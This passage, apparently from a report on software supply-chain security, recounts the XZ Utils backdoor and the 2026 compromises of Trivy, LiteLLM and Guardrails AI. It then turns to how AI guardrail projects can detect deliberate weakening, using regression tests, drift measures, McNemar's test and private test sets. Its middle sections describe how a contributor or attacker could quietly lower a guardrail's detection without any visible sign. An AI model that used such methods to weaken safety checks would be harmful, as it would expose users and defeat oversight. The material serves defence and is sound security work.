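| By 30 December 2022 | Commit rights |
| By 18 March 2023 | The ability to publish releases |
| 20 March 2023 | OSS-Fuzz's reports of flaws in XZ Utils |
| 19 January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

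The date of Jia Tan's first release is uncertain. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates it to 13 December 2022, three months earlier than Russ Cox does. Either way, Jia Tan was publishing releases less than 18 months after sending a first patch. Each step saved Collin some work, so it would have looked like the help he needed.

Collin kept sole access to the project's original website and its own copy of the repository, according to *xz backdoor*, his statement on the attack, published under the username Larhzu (2024). He could therefore continue working there when GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts after the discovery.

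Jia Tan published the first backdoored version, 5.6.0, on 24 February 2024 and the second, 5.6.1, on 9 March. Both had Jia Tan's genuine signature, so a user who checked it would have correctly concluded that the release came from an official maintainer.

The attacker still needed Linux distributions to adopt the new versions. Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora developer in February. On 25 March, an account called Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1, and two accounts with similar kinds of email address supported the request. When a Debian contributor objected to such a large update by someone other than the package's maintainer, one of the accounts replied, "can this just be fixed?" Debian updated the package on 27 March. The database developer Andres Freund reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and publicly on 29 March.

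### The libarchive change, 2021

libarchive is a library for reading and writing archives, which pack many files into one. The names of files in an archive can contain control characters, invisible codes that a terminal window treats as instructions instead of displaying them. libarchive used to filter these characters out of its error messages. In November 2021, Jia Tan opened a pull request to add some explanatory text to a warning. The pull request did this, but it also replaced the function that filtered the characters with an ordinary one that did not.

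A libarchive maintainer merged the change without any discussion, according to Evan Boehs's *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*. Anyone who compared the change with its description could see the extra edit, but it was easy to take for routine tidying because the replacement is a commonly used standard function.

Developers restored the filter in March 2024, after the xz attack gave them a reason to look at Jia Tan's other work. Solar Designer (2024) called the loss minor in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a post to a security mailing list. He wrote that the loss could not have supported a large-scale attack and that most command-line tools don't filter file names at all. He guessed that Jia Tan had been testing whether the project would accept changes that lowered security. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) call the change suspicious in *On the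 critical path to implant backdoors*, but are uncertain whether it was related to the backdoor.

An honest newcomer could have made the same edit without knowing why the filter was there. The edit looks suspicious almost entirely because of what Jia Tan did more than two years later, so the libarchive maintainers could not have shared that suspicion in 2021. They could have noticed that the pull request removed a filter and asked why.

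### The OSS-Fuzz change, 2023

In June 2023, Hans Jansen, the account that later lobbied Debian, contributed a feature to XZ Utils that picks the fastest version of a function when a program starts. Collin reworked the final patch and Jia Tan merged it. The backdoor later depended on this feature. OSS-Fuzz continuously tests widely used open-source programs by fuzzing, the method Lily also uses, to find errors such as memory faults. On 7 July, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch the feature off when testing XZ Utils, because the feature was incompatible with a tool that detects memory errors. From then on, OSS-Fuzz tested a different version of the software from the one users would run.

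Two earlier decisions made this request easy to accept. In March, Jia Tan had replaced Collin as OSS-Fuzz's main contact for XZ Utils, and Collin had confirmed in writing that Jia Tan was a co-maintainer. OSS-Fuzz also had a bot that checked whether the sender of a pull request was a listed contact and had contributed to the project before. Jia Tan met both conditions, so the bot labelled the request ready to merge, and OSS-Fuzz quickly accepted it. According to Lins and colleagues, the Google security engineer Jonathan Metzman later explained that developers decide which parts of their projects OSS-Fuzz tests.

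Google's policy let the person responsible for a project's code also reduce the testing of that code, and the bot checked only who was asking. The policy is understandable, because a service that tests many projects can't know each one's code as well as its maintainers do.

Analysts are unsure what Jia Tan intended. Russ Cox writes that the change "may well be innocuous on its own", although it also laid groundwork for using the feature later. Lins and colleagues write that it disabled checks to help the backdoor avoid detection, but they too accept that the feature had compatibility problems with OSS-Fuzz. Both accounts could be correct, since an attacker can exploit a real technical problem. Przymus and Durieux could not determine whether Jansen's original patches were a real improvement or part of the plan.

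### The sandbox change, 2024

A sandbox limits what a program may do, which reduces the damage an attacker can cause by exploiting a flaw in it. On Linux, the xz command can use a sandbox called Landlock, but some systems lack it. The build process tests for Landlock and leaves the sandbox out if the test fails. Jia Tan rewrote this test on 26 February 2024, two days after the first backdoored release. The stated purpose was reasonable, because the old test looked only for one file and the new one would check that the necessary functions worked. But the new test contained a one-character error that made it fail every time, even on systems with Landlock.

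Velvindron (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the weakened test shipped in version 5.6.1. It may have affected only some users, because XZ Utils has two build systems and Collin's repair on 30 March applied only to one, CMake. Russ Cox's timeline places the error in the other build system, but Collin's account is probably more reliable because he fixed the error.

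The project's records list Collin as the change's committer. Russ Cox considered whether Jia Tan had forged this entry, but thought it more likely that Collin had missed the error. Collin's later review, published on the website of his project Tukaani, found no signs of forgery. Collin, who knew the software best, had therefore probably accepted the change himself.

Collin called the test "sabotaged", and the timing supports him. The error alone would not be enough evidence, because Jia Tan also made many ordinary mistakes. Collin's review lists them, including a memory leak, a copy-and-paste mistake and several typos, and treats them as mistakes any programmer could make. The purpose of the sabotage is unclear. Russ Cox points out that Landlock protects the xz command, but the known backdoor was in the library that other programs use. He suspects that the attacker was preparing for something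 else.

Users could not easily notice that the sandbox was missing, because xz behaved as it would on an older system without Landlock. Leaving the sandbox out on such systems is sensible, since the program might otherwise not run. The project could have caught the error by building xz on a computer known to support Landlock and checking that the sandbox was active.

### Eight malicious commits

Przymus and Durieux collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages to reconstruct how the attacker worked. They report that only eight commits contained malicious code, all from 2024. Collin also gives eight as the number of commits he would have had to drop to remove the malicious files from the project's history. It isn't clear whether the eight include the sandbox change, which added no such file. The libarchive and OSS-Fuzz changes belong to other projects.

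Securelist credits the Jia Tan account with more than 500 patches to several projects since early 2022. This count may not be exactly comparable with the count of malicious contributions, but together they suggest that fewer than 2% of the account's contributions were malicious. Most of Jia Tan's contributions to XZ Utils were documentation and translation. Jia Tan also answered users' questions, improved the automated tests and reviewed other people's code. Przymus and Durieux judged the reviews reasonable, even when the code was complicated.

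After the attack, Collin reviewed nearly three years of this work and marked almost all of it "OK". He published the finished review, together with clean releases, on 29 May 2024, two months after Freund's announcement. A maintainer who had studied the record in December 2023 would therefore have had little reason to withdraw Jia Tan's access.

If someone makes 500 changes and none is harmful, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the rate of harmful changes is below about 0.6%, provided the next change comes from the same process as the earlier ones. That assumption may not hold for an attacker, who can decide when to start causing harm and will probably prefer to wait until they have access. A clean record is better evidence of competence than of good intent, because an incompetent contributor can't easily fake hundreds of good patches.

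Suppose that one in 1,000 new contributors is hostile, and that half of the hostile ones reveal themselves within a year. Among contributors with a clean first year, about one in 2,000 is still hostile. That is half the original rate, but the remaining attackers are the patient ones. If the project then gives commit rights to contributors with clean records, each of these attackers can do far more damage than a stranger could.

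The record would be even less informative if Jia Tan was honest at first. According to *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), nobody has identified the attacker. Securelist offers three explanations of who was behind the attack: a small team that planned it for years, one person with several identities, or a team that manipulated a legitimate maintainer in early 2024. In the third case, the complaints of 2022 could have been a coincidence, and even a perfect background check that year would have found nothing. The malicious commits came at different times of day from most of Jia Tan's earlier work, which might mean that a second person used the account, or only that the attacker was in a hurry.

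Some security practitioners still hope to recognise attackers from their contribution history. In a discussion among 18 people from 17 companies, summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025), one participant argued that a single commit shows little about intent, but that all of a person's commits over time show more. Przymus and Durieux found patterns that look suspicious in hindsight, such as rapid changes in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on the project, but concluded that these are often indistinguishable from the behaviour of a skilled and enthusiastic volunteer. A tool that flagged people with these patterns would mostly flag a small project's most valuable contributors.

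Other participants in the discussion assumed that any commit might be malicious, whoever sent it. This avoids judging character, but it takes more reviewing time, which Collin did not have. Tracking what each person has access to is a quicker precaution. By early 2024, Jia Tan could merge changes, publish releases, receive reports of flaws and reduce the project's testing. Collin could have noticed this concentration of access without suspecting Jia Tan of anything.

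### Openness, skill and luck in the discovery

Freund, who develops the PostgreSQL database and works at Microsoft, gave his account in a comment on LWN, in *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024). He was measuring very small differences in speed and wanted the computer to be otherwise idle. The program that handles remote logins was using a surprising amount of processor time, although the login attempts were failing immediately because of wrong usernames. In the popular version, which Mastronardi's book also tells, he noticed that logging in took half a second too long, but Freund wrote that he "didn't even notice it" while logging in.

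Freund used a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, and the results led him to the XZ Utils library. He then remembered that a few weeks earlier, his automated PostgreSQL tests had produced an odd warning from Valgrind, the memory checker involved in the Debian OpenSSL case. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explained that he at first suspected tampering with Debian's copy of the library but traced the problem to the official releases.

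One reading is that openness worked. Freund had no role in XZ Utils, but he could examine its code and release files without asking permission from its two maintainers, one of whom was the attacker. Debian returned to an older version the same day he reported the backdoor. The backdoored releases had been public for about five weeks, compared with almost 20 months for the OpenSSL flaw, and had reached only test versions of the major distributions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

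The other reading is that everyone was lucky. Freund found the backdoor because it happened to slow down a program on his computer while he was measuring speed, and because he remembered an unexplained warning he had seen earlier. Nobody had found it by reviewing the code. Freund wrote that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences".

His skill mattered too. He said on the podcast Oxide and Friends that he had worked on PostgreSQL for about 15 years and was probably among the people who had worked most on its performance, which gave him a good starting point. Other people had seen symptoms but had not reached the same conclusion. According to Russ Cox, Red Hat's distributions began to show Valgrind errors on 4 March. Jia Tan then published a supposed fix that drew attention away from the real cause.

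The attack might have failed even without Freund. The backdoor reached the login program through another piece of software, systemd. On 5 March, systemd's developers merged a change that stopped it from loading the XZ Utils library. Russ Cox thinks the change would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it. The developers did not know about the backdoor and were reducing dependencies for other reasons.

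Openness clearly helped Freund once he was suspicious, and it helped others check his findings and respond within hours. It did much less to make anyone suspicious. The libarchive change was public for more than two years before anyone objected, and the sandbox error stayed in place until people knew about the backdoor. One discovery also can't show how often outsiders catch such attacks. Luck is therefore the better explanation for the detection, while openness better explains what came afterwards.

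### What applies to small safety-tool projects

Many projects depend on as few people as XZ Utils did. Ferreira (2026), in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, reports that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid maintainers. If a guardrail library's only active maintainer is tired, they will welcome someone who fixes bugs, answers questions and offers to handle releases. Most volunteers like this are honest. Complaints about slow reviews may show that the project needs help, but they aren't evidence that a particular volunteer can be trusted with commit rights.

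Tools that companies maintain are less exposed to this. Microsoft lets only members of its AI Red Team merge changes to PyRIT, so a volunteer can't earn that right through years of useful patches. But a company's tool can still depend on outside components that one or two volunteers maintain, just as many Linux companies depended on Collin.

The OSS-Fuzz case has a close parallel in safety tools. A volunteer who has written most of a guardrail's rules for threats in Swahili might ask the project to drop a slow Swahili test that keeps failing for technical reasons. The other maintainers don't read Swahili, so they would probably agree, and the reason may well be true. But agreeing would let the person who writes the rules decide how well the project tests them. The maintainers could instead ask a second Swahili speaker, or keep the test and run it less often.

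The sandbox case also applies to any guardrail that switches off an optional check when a component is missing. The application keeps answering users, and an operator may assume the check is still running. A developer can detect this by sending a few known attacks through the finished application and confirming that each expected check responds.

An attacker would probably gain less from weakening a safety tool than from the xz backdoor, which could have given access to a huge number of servers and might justify years of preparation. A weakened guardrail lets more harmful requests through in the products that use it, but an attacker may find it easier to look for a request that the existing guardrail already misses. Few people would spend two years on a small safety tool for that. However, building a good record is getting easier. Przymus and Durieux warned that language models could make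 believable contributions easier to produce. They suggested crediting automated changes to the software that made them, so that the person who submits them does not earn trust for the software's work.

Safety projects also can't expect sabotage to be discovered the way the XZ Utils backdoor was. Freund found that backdoor because it used processor time and triggered a memory warning. A guardrail with a higher threshold runs at the same speed and produces no warnings, so an outsider with Freund's skills would have nothing unusual to investigate. A user who runs a fixed set of known attacks before each upgrade could see that the guardrail blocks fewer of them, then use the public code to trace the change that caused it.

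## Attacks on AI and security tools through their release systems

Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for more than a year before gaining the ability to publish its releases. In spring 2026, attackers gained the same ability for the security scanner Trivy, the AI library LiteLLM and the guardrail framework Guardrails AI by stealing credentials, such as passwords or access tokens. Users of each tool received malicious code that had bypassed the project's normal review. The code stole passwords and other secrets, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that it made Trivy or Guardrails AI detect fewer problems.

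### Trivy, 19 March

Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes. Projects often run it automatically, sometimes in the same system that holds the credentials for their own releases. A malicious version of Trivy can therefore access secrets it doesn't need for scanning.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's automation in late February and stole a privileged access token. The security company BoostSecurity (2026) calls this a "Pwn Request", an attack that abuses the automation a project runs on incoming pull requests. A stranger can do harm just by opening a pull request, even one that every reviewer would reject. BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) adds that the scanner poutine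 had identified the weakness months earlier, but nobody had fixed it.

The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials. Trivy's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), says that the replacement took a few days and that the attacker may have used a token that still worked during that time to steal the new credentials. BoostSecurity was still investigating how the attacker had regained access when it wrote about the March attack.

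The configuration mistake is better supported than the explanation offered by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. In CyberScoop's *Experts warn of a ‘loud and aggressive’ extortion wave following Trivy hack* (2026), Mandiant executive Charles Carmakal said the company believed the credentials had not come from the victim's own environment. He thought a partner's systems or an engineer's personal computer were among the likelier sources. But he spoke within days of the attack, while Mandiant was still looking for the cause. Aqua Security kept to its account after another week of investigation with outside specialists, and BoostSecurity also traces the attack to Trivy's automation. Carmakal may still be right about some of the credentials, because the attacker used more than one set.

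On 19 March, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion component to malicious code, so a project that had deliberately stayed on an older version could still receive it. The malicious program was available for about three hours and the companion component for about 12. Aqua Security believed it had contained the attack that evening. Three days later, the attacker made some of the company's internal repositories public and published two more malicious versions, which were available for about ten hours.

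The best-documented victim is the European Commission, which received the malicious version through its normal software updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers used Trivy to steal a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts. They obtained the key on 19 March, five days before the Commission's security team received the first alerts. The attackers took about 91.7 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and the content of some emails. An extortion group published the data on 28 March. The total harm is less certain. Carmakal knew of more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments, but the figure of up to 10,000 victims in CyberScoop's article was a forecast.

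Aqua Security removed the malicious versions, repaired or deleted the redirected labels, and revoked credentials across its open-source projects. It found no sign that its paid product was affected. That product uses a separate copy of Trivy, which lags behind the public version and receives new code only after a security review.

### LiteLLM, 24 March

LiteLLM lets an application use language models from many companies through one interface, so it often has access to the keys for all of them. Its developers used Trivy for security checks in their release system. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons why this exposed LiteLLM's own credentials. The developers had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so their system could use a malicious one. The scan ran in the same environment as the other release steps, and long-lived publishing credentials were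 stored there.

Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, describe this as their current understanding. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also says the company believes the attack began with Trivy, though elsewhere it says more cautiously that the two "may be linked". PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes both this attack and one on telnyx, another Python library, to Trivy.

Attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's usual release process. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on the mozilla.ai blog, the source code on GitHub stayed clean throughout, so checking it alone would not have revealed the attack.

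LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI says two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible. According to the security company Integrity360's timeline, researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the malware 69 minutes after the first upload. If LiteLLM's figure were right, PyPI would already have quarantined the malware by then.

Users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. The package normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 260,000 over the same period. From this, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. The number of victims is probably much smaller than the number of downloads, because one company's automated systems can download a package many times. PyPI does not estimate how many people lost credentials.

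LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired Mandiant to investigate and paused releases. It also compared 20 earlier versions with the public source code and found them clean. On 30 March, six days after the attack, it published a new version from a rebuilt release system that better separates publishing from other steps.

### Guardrails AI, 11 May

The third attack was on Guardrails AI, an AI safety tool. At about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May, an attacker published a malicious version to PyPI. According to the security vendor Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, which draws on the project's own advisory, the attacker had stolen an employee's GitHub token and used it to reach the credentials for publishing releases.

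Gurucul does not trace that token to Trivy or LiteLLM, but the attacks share a suspected culprit, a group called TeamPCP. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, attributes the Guardrails AI malware to TeamPCP and describes it as part of a self-spreading campaign. Aqua Security considers the group a plausible suspect in the Trivy attack. The malware there contained the group's name, which someone else could have planted, but the methods also resembled the group's earlier work.

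Security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI then quarantined the project, which protected users but also temporarily prevented them from installing clean versions from PyPI. In an advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), the maintainers told users to return to the previous version, which they could get from GitHub in the meantime. They told anyone who had installed the malicious version to replace every credential their computer could access. The maintainers also set 13 May as the date for cancelling all keys to two of their own services, and later released a safe new version.

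The harm to users is unknown. According to NVD, the maintainers found no evidence that the attackers had taken user data through the project's systems. That doesn't rule out theft from people who installed the package, because the malware ran on their own computers and contacted a server outside the project. The number of downloads was probably modest. At the rate of 250,000 a month that Harvey reported in September, there would have been about 700 in two hours, some of them of older versions.

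### Why weakened detection would produce fewer signals

The Trivy malware ran before or alongside the real scan, so users saw the output they expected. Gurucul compared the malicious Guardrails AI package with the previous, clean version and found about 15 added lines in one file. The other files, including any that contained checks, were unchanged. Neither Aqua Security nor Gurucul reports detection rates for the malicious versions, but the changes they describe give no reason to expect that detection got worse. The attackers used their control over what users installed to steal credentials, but they could have used it to alter the checks.

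People can notice signs of theft without knowing how well a guardrail works. The Commission's security team received alerts about unusual account activity and network traffic. A fault in the malware in LiteLLM crashed a researcher's computer, and users sent PyPI 13 reports about the package. The malicious Guardrails AI package downloaded and ran a program from an unfamiliar server, which is suspicious in any software.

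If the attacker had only raised a threshold in Guardrails AI, the package would have shown none of these signs. Even if a user had measured the change and reported it, PyPI's administrators would have had to decide whether a guardrail that catches 85% of attacks instead of 95% counts as malware. They would probably have referred the user to the maintainers.

PyPI recommends that developers avoid very new versions, for example by waiting three days before installing them. That wait would have protected them from the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Guardrails AI, because other people found the malware within hours. It would protect them much less from a weakened guardrail, because waiting only helps if someone measures the detection rate in that time.

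Accidental and suspicious losses of protection have persisted far longer than these thefts. The OpenSSL flaw survived for almost 20 months, and libarchive's missing filter for more than two years. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it leaves out any theft that nobody has noticed. Still, people discovered each of those losses through luck or because of another attack, while they found the 2026 malware by noticing what it did.

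### Deliberate weakening in the public record

None of the three attacks involved maintainers accepting an outsider's contribution that deliberately weakened an AI guardrail or scanner. According to Trivy's advisory, the malicious code never entered the project's main branch, the version of the code that developers build on. Dholakia and Jaff report the same for LiteLLM. Reviewers on both projects therefore had no chance to approve or reject the malicious code.

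The closest well-documented cases come from other kinds of software. Jia Tan's change to the XZ Utils sandbox was probably sabotage, but Jia Tan was already a co-maintainer. The libarchive change came from an outsider, passed review, and removed a protection, but nobody has established that the removal was deliberate.

These cases don't show whether someone has done the same to an AI safety tool. Even a thorough search of public reports would find a case only if someone had noticed the fall in detection, traced it to one change, concluded that the contributor intended it and published that conclusion. If each of these four steps happened half the time, the public would hear about one case in 16. The third step is particularly doubtful, because a maintainer who finds a badly chosen threshold will usually correct it and move on, and the project's history will then show an ordinary bug fix.

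Researchers could look for such cases more directly by running old releases of popular guardrails on the same collection of attacks and examining the changes behind any sudden drop in detection. This would reveal losses of protection that no one had reported, though in most cases the contributor's intent would probably remain uncertain.

### Costs and rewards of the three routes

The public record contains a well-documented example of each of the three routes for a harmful change.

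| Route | Example | Time and effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's pull request | Wu and Lu's Linux patches, 2020 | A few short patches sent over about two weeks | Maintainers stopped all three flawed patches |
| Trusted contributor | XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024 | More than two years of mostly useful work | Backdoor reached test versions of major Linux distributions, with no known use |
| Stolen credentials | LiteLLM, 2026 | Five days from the malicious Trivy release to the first LiteLLM upload | More than 119,000 downloads in about two and a half hours |

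Single examples can't show how often each route succeeds, and projects rarely announce failed thefts. But the routes took such different amounts of time that the comparison is still informative. Even counting from the first theft at Trivy in late February, the attackers reached LiteLLM's users within about a month.

For criminals who want money, theft also looks more rewarding than slowly persuading maintainers to weaken a tool. They can use stolen cloud keys and passwords immediately, for extortion or to get into another project. To benefit from a lower detection rate, they also need a harmful request that the old version would have blocked and a product that has installed the new one. It may be easier to find a request that already gets through.

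This argument is weaker for an attacker who wants a lasting weakness in many products. The malicious releases of 2026 lasted for hours, whereas a change that passes review stays in every release the maintainers publish until someone removes it. At 250,000 downloads a month, a weakened version of Guardrails AI that went unnoticed for six months would have about 1.5 million downloads, compared with perhaps 700 for the malicious version of 11 May. That is more than 2,000 times as many, although downloads are a crude measure of users. A state that wanted reliable access to a dangerous capability, for example, might value a lasting weakness more than a quick profit.

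The relative difficulty of the three routes may also change. AI tools are making plausible contributions easier to produce, and projects that adopt short-lived publishing credentials will make stolen ones harder to use. A guardrail project with time for only one improvement should probably secure its release system first, because attackers have already used that route against Guardrails AI. As more projects secure their release systems, the other two routes will become relatively more attractive to attackers.

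## Regression tests that measure protection

Even a secure release system will deliver a harmful change if the maintainers have merged it. Maintainers can check whether a change weakens protection by running a regression test, which compares the new version of a tool with the old one to find what has become worse.

### Comparing two versions case by case

Ordinary software tests check whether the new version does what its author expected. A test of protection also needs the old version's decisions for comparison, and enough cases of each kind to reveal a partial loss. Maintainers of a guardrail could proceed as follows:

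1. Before looking at the change, choose a set of harmful and harmless cases, label each one, and sort them into groups, for example by kind of harm and by language.
2. Run the old and new versions on every case, with the same settings and the same underlying language model.
3. List every case on which the two versions decide differently.
4. Check each group against a minimum result that the project set in advance.
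5. Have a person read the newly missed attacks and write down why the project accepts each loss. If nobody can give a good reason, the change goes back to its author.

Maintainers should choose the test cases before reading a pull request, because afterward they will tend to test what it was meant to improve. A contributor who wants fewer false alarms on medical questions will naturally supply medical questions, which won't reveal whether the tool now misses more bomb threats.

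Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose similar minimums for companies whose products rely on a language model that its provider can update at any time. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on complex database code, format all structured data correctly and produce no security violations. If an updated model falls short on any of these, the company reviews it before adopting it.

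A separate minimum for each kind of harm prevents a gain against one from making up for a loss against another. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for weighing the costs and risks of AI systems in use, similarly applies a maximum probability to each severe harm. A system that exceeds any of these limits is unacceptable, however useful or cheap it is.

A fixed minimum is not enough by itself. If the minimum is 85% and the tool catches 95% of attacks, a change could remove ten percentage points of protection without breaching it. Limiting the loss from each change is not enough either, because ten changes that lose one point each also add up to ten points. A project can guard against both problems by setting a minimum, limiting the loss per change, and comparing every release with the same older release, such as one from a year earlier.

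### A loss that the total hides

In a hypothetical example, a project tests a change to its guardrail on 2,000 attacks in ten groups of 200. The old version catches 1,800 attacks and the new one 1,790, so the detection rate falls from 90% to 89.5%. Detection has become much worse in one group, perhaps threats in Swahili, but a busy maintainer might accept the small overall drop without looking further.

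| | Attacks | Old version caught | New version caught | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili threats | 200 | 180 (90%) | 135 (67.5%) | 45 | 0 |
| Other nine groups | 1,800 | 1,620 (90%) | 1,655 (91.9%) | 15 | 50 |
| All attacks | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 1,790 (89.5%) | 60 | 50 |

The new version is better in the other nine groups combined, so the total hardly changes. An English-speaking maintainer who tried it by hand would probably be pleased.

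Abbas and colleagues define a measure of drift, D, as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request. For attacks in a test set, this is:

D = (b + c) / n

Here b is the number of newly missed attacks, c the number newly caught and n the total. In the example, D is (60 + 50) / 2,000, or 5.5%, which is 11 times the half-point fall in the detection rate. A maintainer who sees both figures knows that many gains and losses have cancelled out. Among the Swahili threats, D is 22.5%.

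D does not show whether a change is good or bad. It would also be 5.5% if the new version had caught 110 more attacks and missed none that the old one caught. Abbas and colleagues therefore treat a nonzero D as a reason to inspect the changed cases, not as a failure. D also leaves out the 150 attacks that both versions miss and any changes within the same type of decision. If both versions decide to mask a phone number but the new one leaves four digits visible, the difference does not add to D.

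D also depends on the mix of cases, as accuracy does. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and the change affects only attacks, D for all requests would be 0.0055%, which looks negligible. Maintainers should therefore calculate D separately for harmless cases and for each group of attacks.

To measure only the losses, they can use the negative flip rate, which Sheng and Lu define as the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. It is 3.3% for all attacks (60 of 1,800) and 25% for the Swahili threats (45 of 180).

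### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two sets of yes-or-no results on the same cases. It uses only the cases on which the two versions disagree. If the change made no overall difference to attacks of a certain kind, each changed decision would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the actual numbers are from an even split:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

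For all 2,000 attacks, the statistic is (60 − 50)² / 110, or 0.91. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. For the Swahili threats, the statistic is 45² / 45, or 45. Under the same assumption, all 45 changed decisions would be losses about one time in 35 trillion.

The usual cut-off for a single test is 3.84, which a result will exceed by chance alone about 5% of the time. But a project that tests ten groups has up to about a 40% chance that at least one result will exceed it by luck. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by ten, which raises the cut-off for each group to 7.88. The result for the Swahili threats is far above 7.88, while the overall result is below even 3.84.

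A statistical test helps maintainers judge whether the guardrail will also miss similar attacks that are not in the set. If the guardrail always makes the same decision about the same text, they don't need the test to know that it no longer catches those 45 attacks. The test works only if the cases are reasonably independent. If the 45 attacks are slight variations on one sentence, they are closer to a single piece of evidence.

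A change can be unsafe even if its result is below the cut-off. If the tool misses seven attacks it used to catch and catches no new ones, the statistic is 7, which is below the cut-off. Those seven misses could lower the detection rate from 90% to 86.5% in a group of 200 cases, or from 90% to 55% in a group of 20. A project with only 20 Swahili cases would have to rely on its minimum result and on someone who can read the missed threats.

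### Tools that change their minds

Like AI reviewers, guardrails that rely on a language model may give different results for the same text each time. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts three to five times each on several of Anthropic's Claude models. Some responses passed every check in one run and failed in another.

This variation can look like an effect of the change. If a guardrail catches a particular attack 80% of the time, two runs of the same version will give different results for it 32% of the time. With 100 such attacks in a set of 2,000, D would be about 1.6% even without a change. Maintainers can measure this background level by first running the old version twice and comparing the results.

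They could also run each case five times and use the majority decision. Two identical versions would then disagree about that attack only 11% of the time. But majority decisions can hide a real loss. If the old version caught an attack 95% of the time and the new one catches it 80% of the time, the majority will usually be "caught" for both, although the new version misses it four times as often. This matters because attackers can try again, and in five independent attempts, the attack will get past the new version at least once about 67% of the time.

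It is therefore better to record how often each version catches each attack. Five runs give only a rough rate for a single attack, but the average over a group of 200 attacks will be much more precise. Maintainers should still count each attack only once in McNemar's test, since five runs of the same text are not five independent cases. Chishti and colleagues list as open problems how many runs are needed, how to set thresholds, and how to tell whether a test set covers enough of what matters.

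### Private cases and fresh cases

If the test set is public, contributors can run it and correct their mistakes before submitting, which saves the maintainers time. But a contributor who keeps adjusting a rule until every public case passes may over-fit it, so that it works on those cases and little else. People can do this without any bad intent. For example, they might add a list of exact phrases when the tool needs to recognise a whole type of threat.

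Maintainers can detect over-fitting by keeping some test cases private. If a new rule catches 95% of the public attacks but only 70% of similar private ones, it probably won't work well in practice. Someone other than the contributor should run the private cases and report only totals for each group. Even totals reveal a little about the cases each time, so the project also needs to limit how often one contributor can request a run and to replace some of the cases regularly. An honest contributor whose change fails can't see which cases it failed on, but a maintainer can help by describing the weakness in general terms or by writing a new public example of it.

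The open-source mail filter SpamAssassin tests its rules on private mail that the project never sees. As Apache SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs* explains, volunteers sort their own recent mail into spam and legitimate messages. Each night, a script downloads the latest rules, runs them on that mail and uploads a log of which rules matched each message, while the messages stay on the volunteer's computer.

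A guardrail project could copy this arrangement. Many companies that use guardrails can't share their customers' conversations, but some could run both versions on a labelled sample and send back the number of changed decisions in each group. The project would have to trust their labels. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes an early period when about 15 people supplied results for roughly a million messages, and it calls the arrangement "largely a trust system". As precautions, SpamAssassin asks applicants about their background and reports each rule's results separately for each volunteer, so a volunteer with very unusual results should stand out.

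Test sets also need new cases, since attackers change their methods. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a permanent set, to check whether old failures have returned, and a fresh set, to see how the tool handles newer attacks. Zhou suggests that testers search for new attacks that work and turn some of them into permanent test cases.

Old test cases can become misleading. A project that tests mostly against attacks from 2024 might report excellent results while its guardrail misses most of what users now face. Apache SpamAssassin's *The Rule-QA application* describes reports that reveal this kind of ageing by showing each rule's hit rate by message age in weeks. But if maintainers delete old cases, a later change could remove protection against those attacks without anyone noticing. They could instead report old and recent cases separately and test the oldest only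 before a release.

Fresh data can also run out. In March 2023, a user reported that SpamAssassin had published no rule updates for more than 15 days. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Bug 8122*, the project needed 100,000 legitimate messages and 60,000 spam messages to calculate new scores. It had 359,282 legitimate messages but only 5,105 spam messages, so its system did not calculate them. A developer explained that the system was working as designed, because scores from so small a sample would be unreliable.

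This precaution stopped a badly tested update but also left users without new updates for over two weeks. In April 2026, Hardin's *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix* suggested that when data ran short for tests that use the network, the project should keep those tests' current scores instead of stopping the whole update. A guardrail project could similarly freeze the rules it can't test and release the others.

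### Approving changes to the tests

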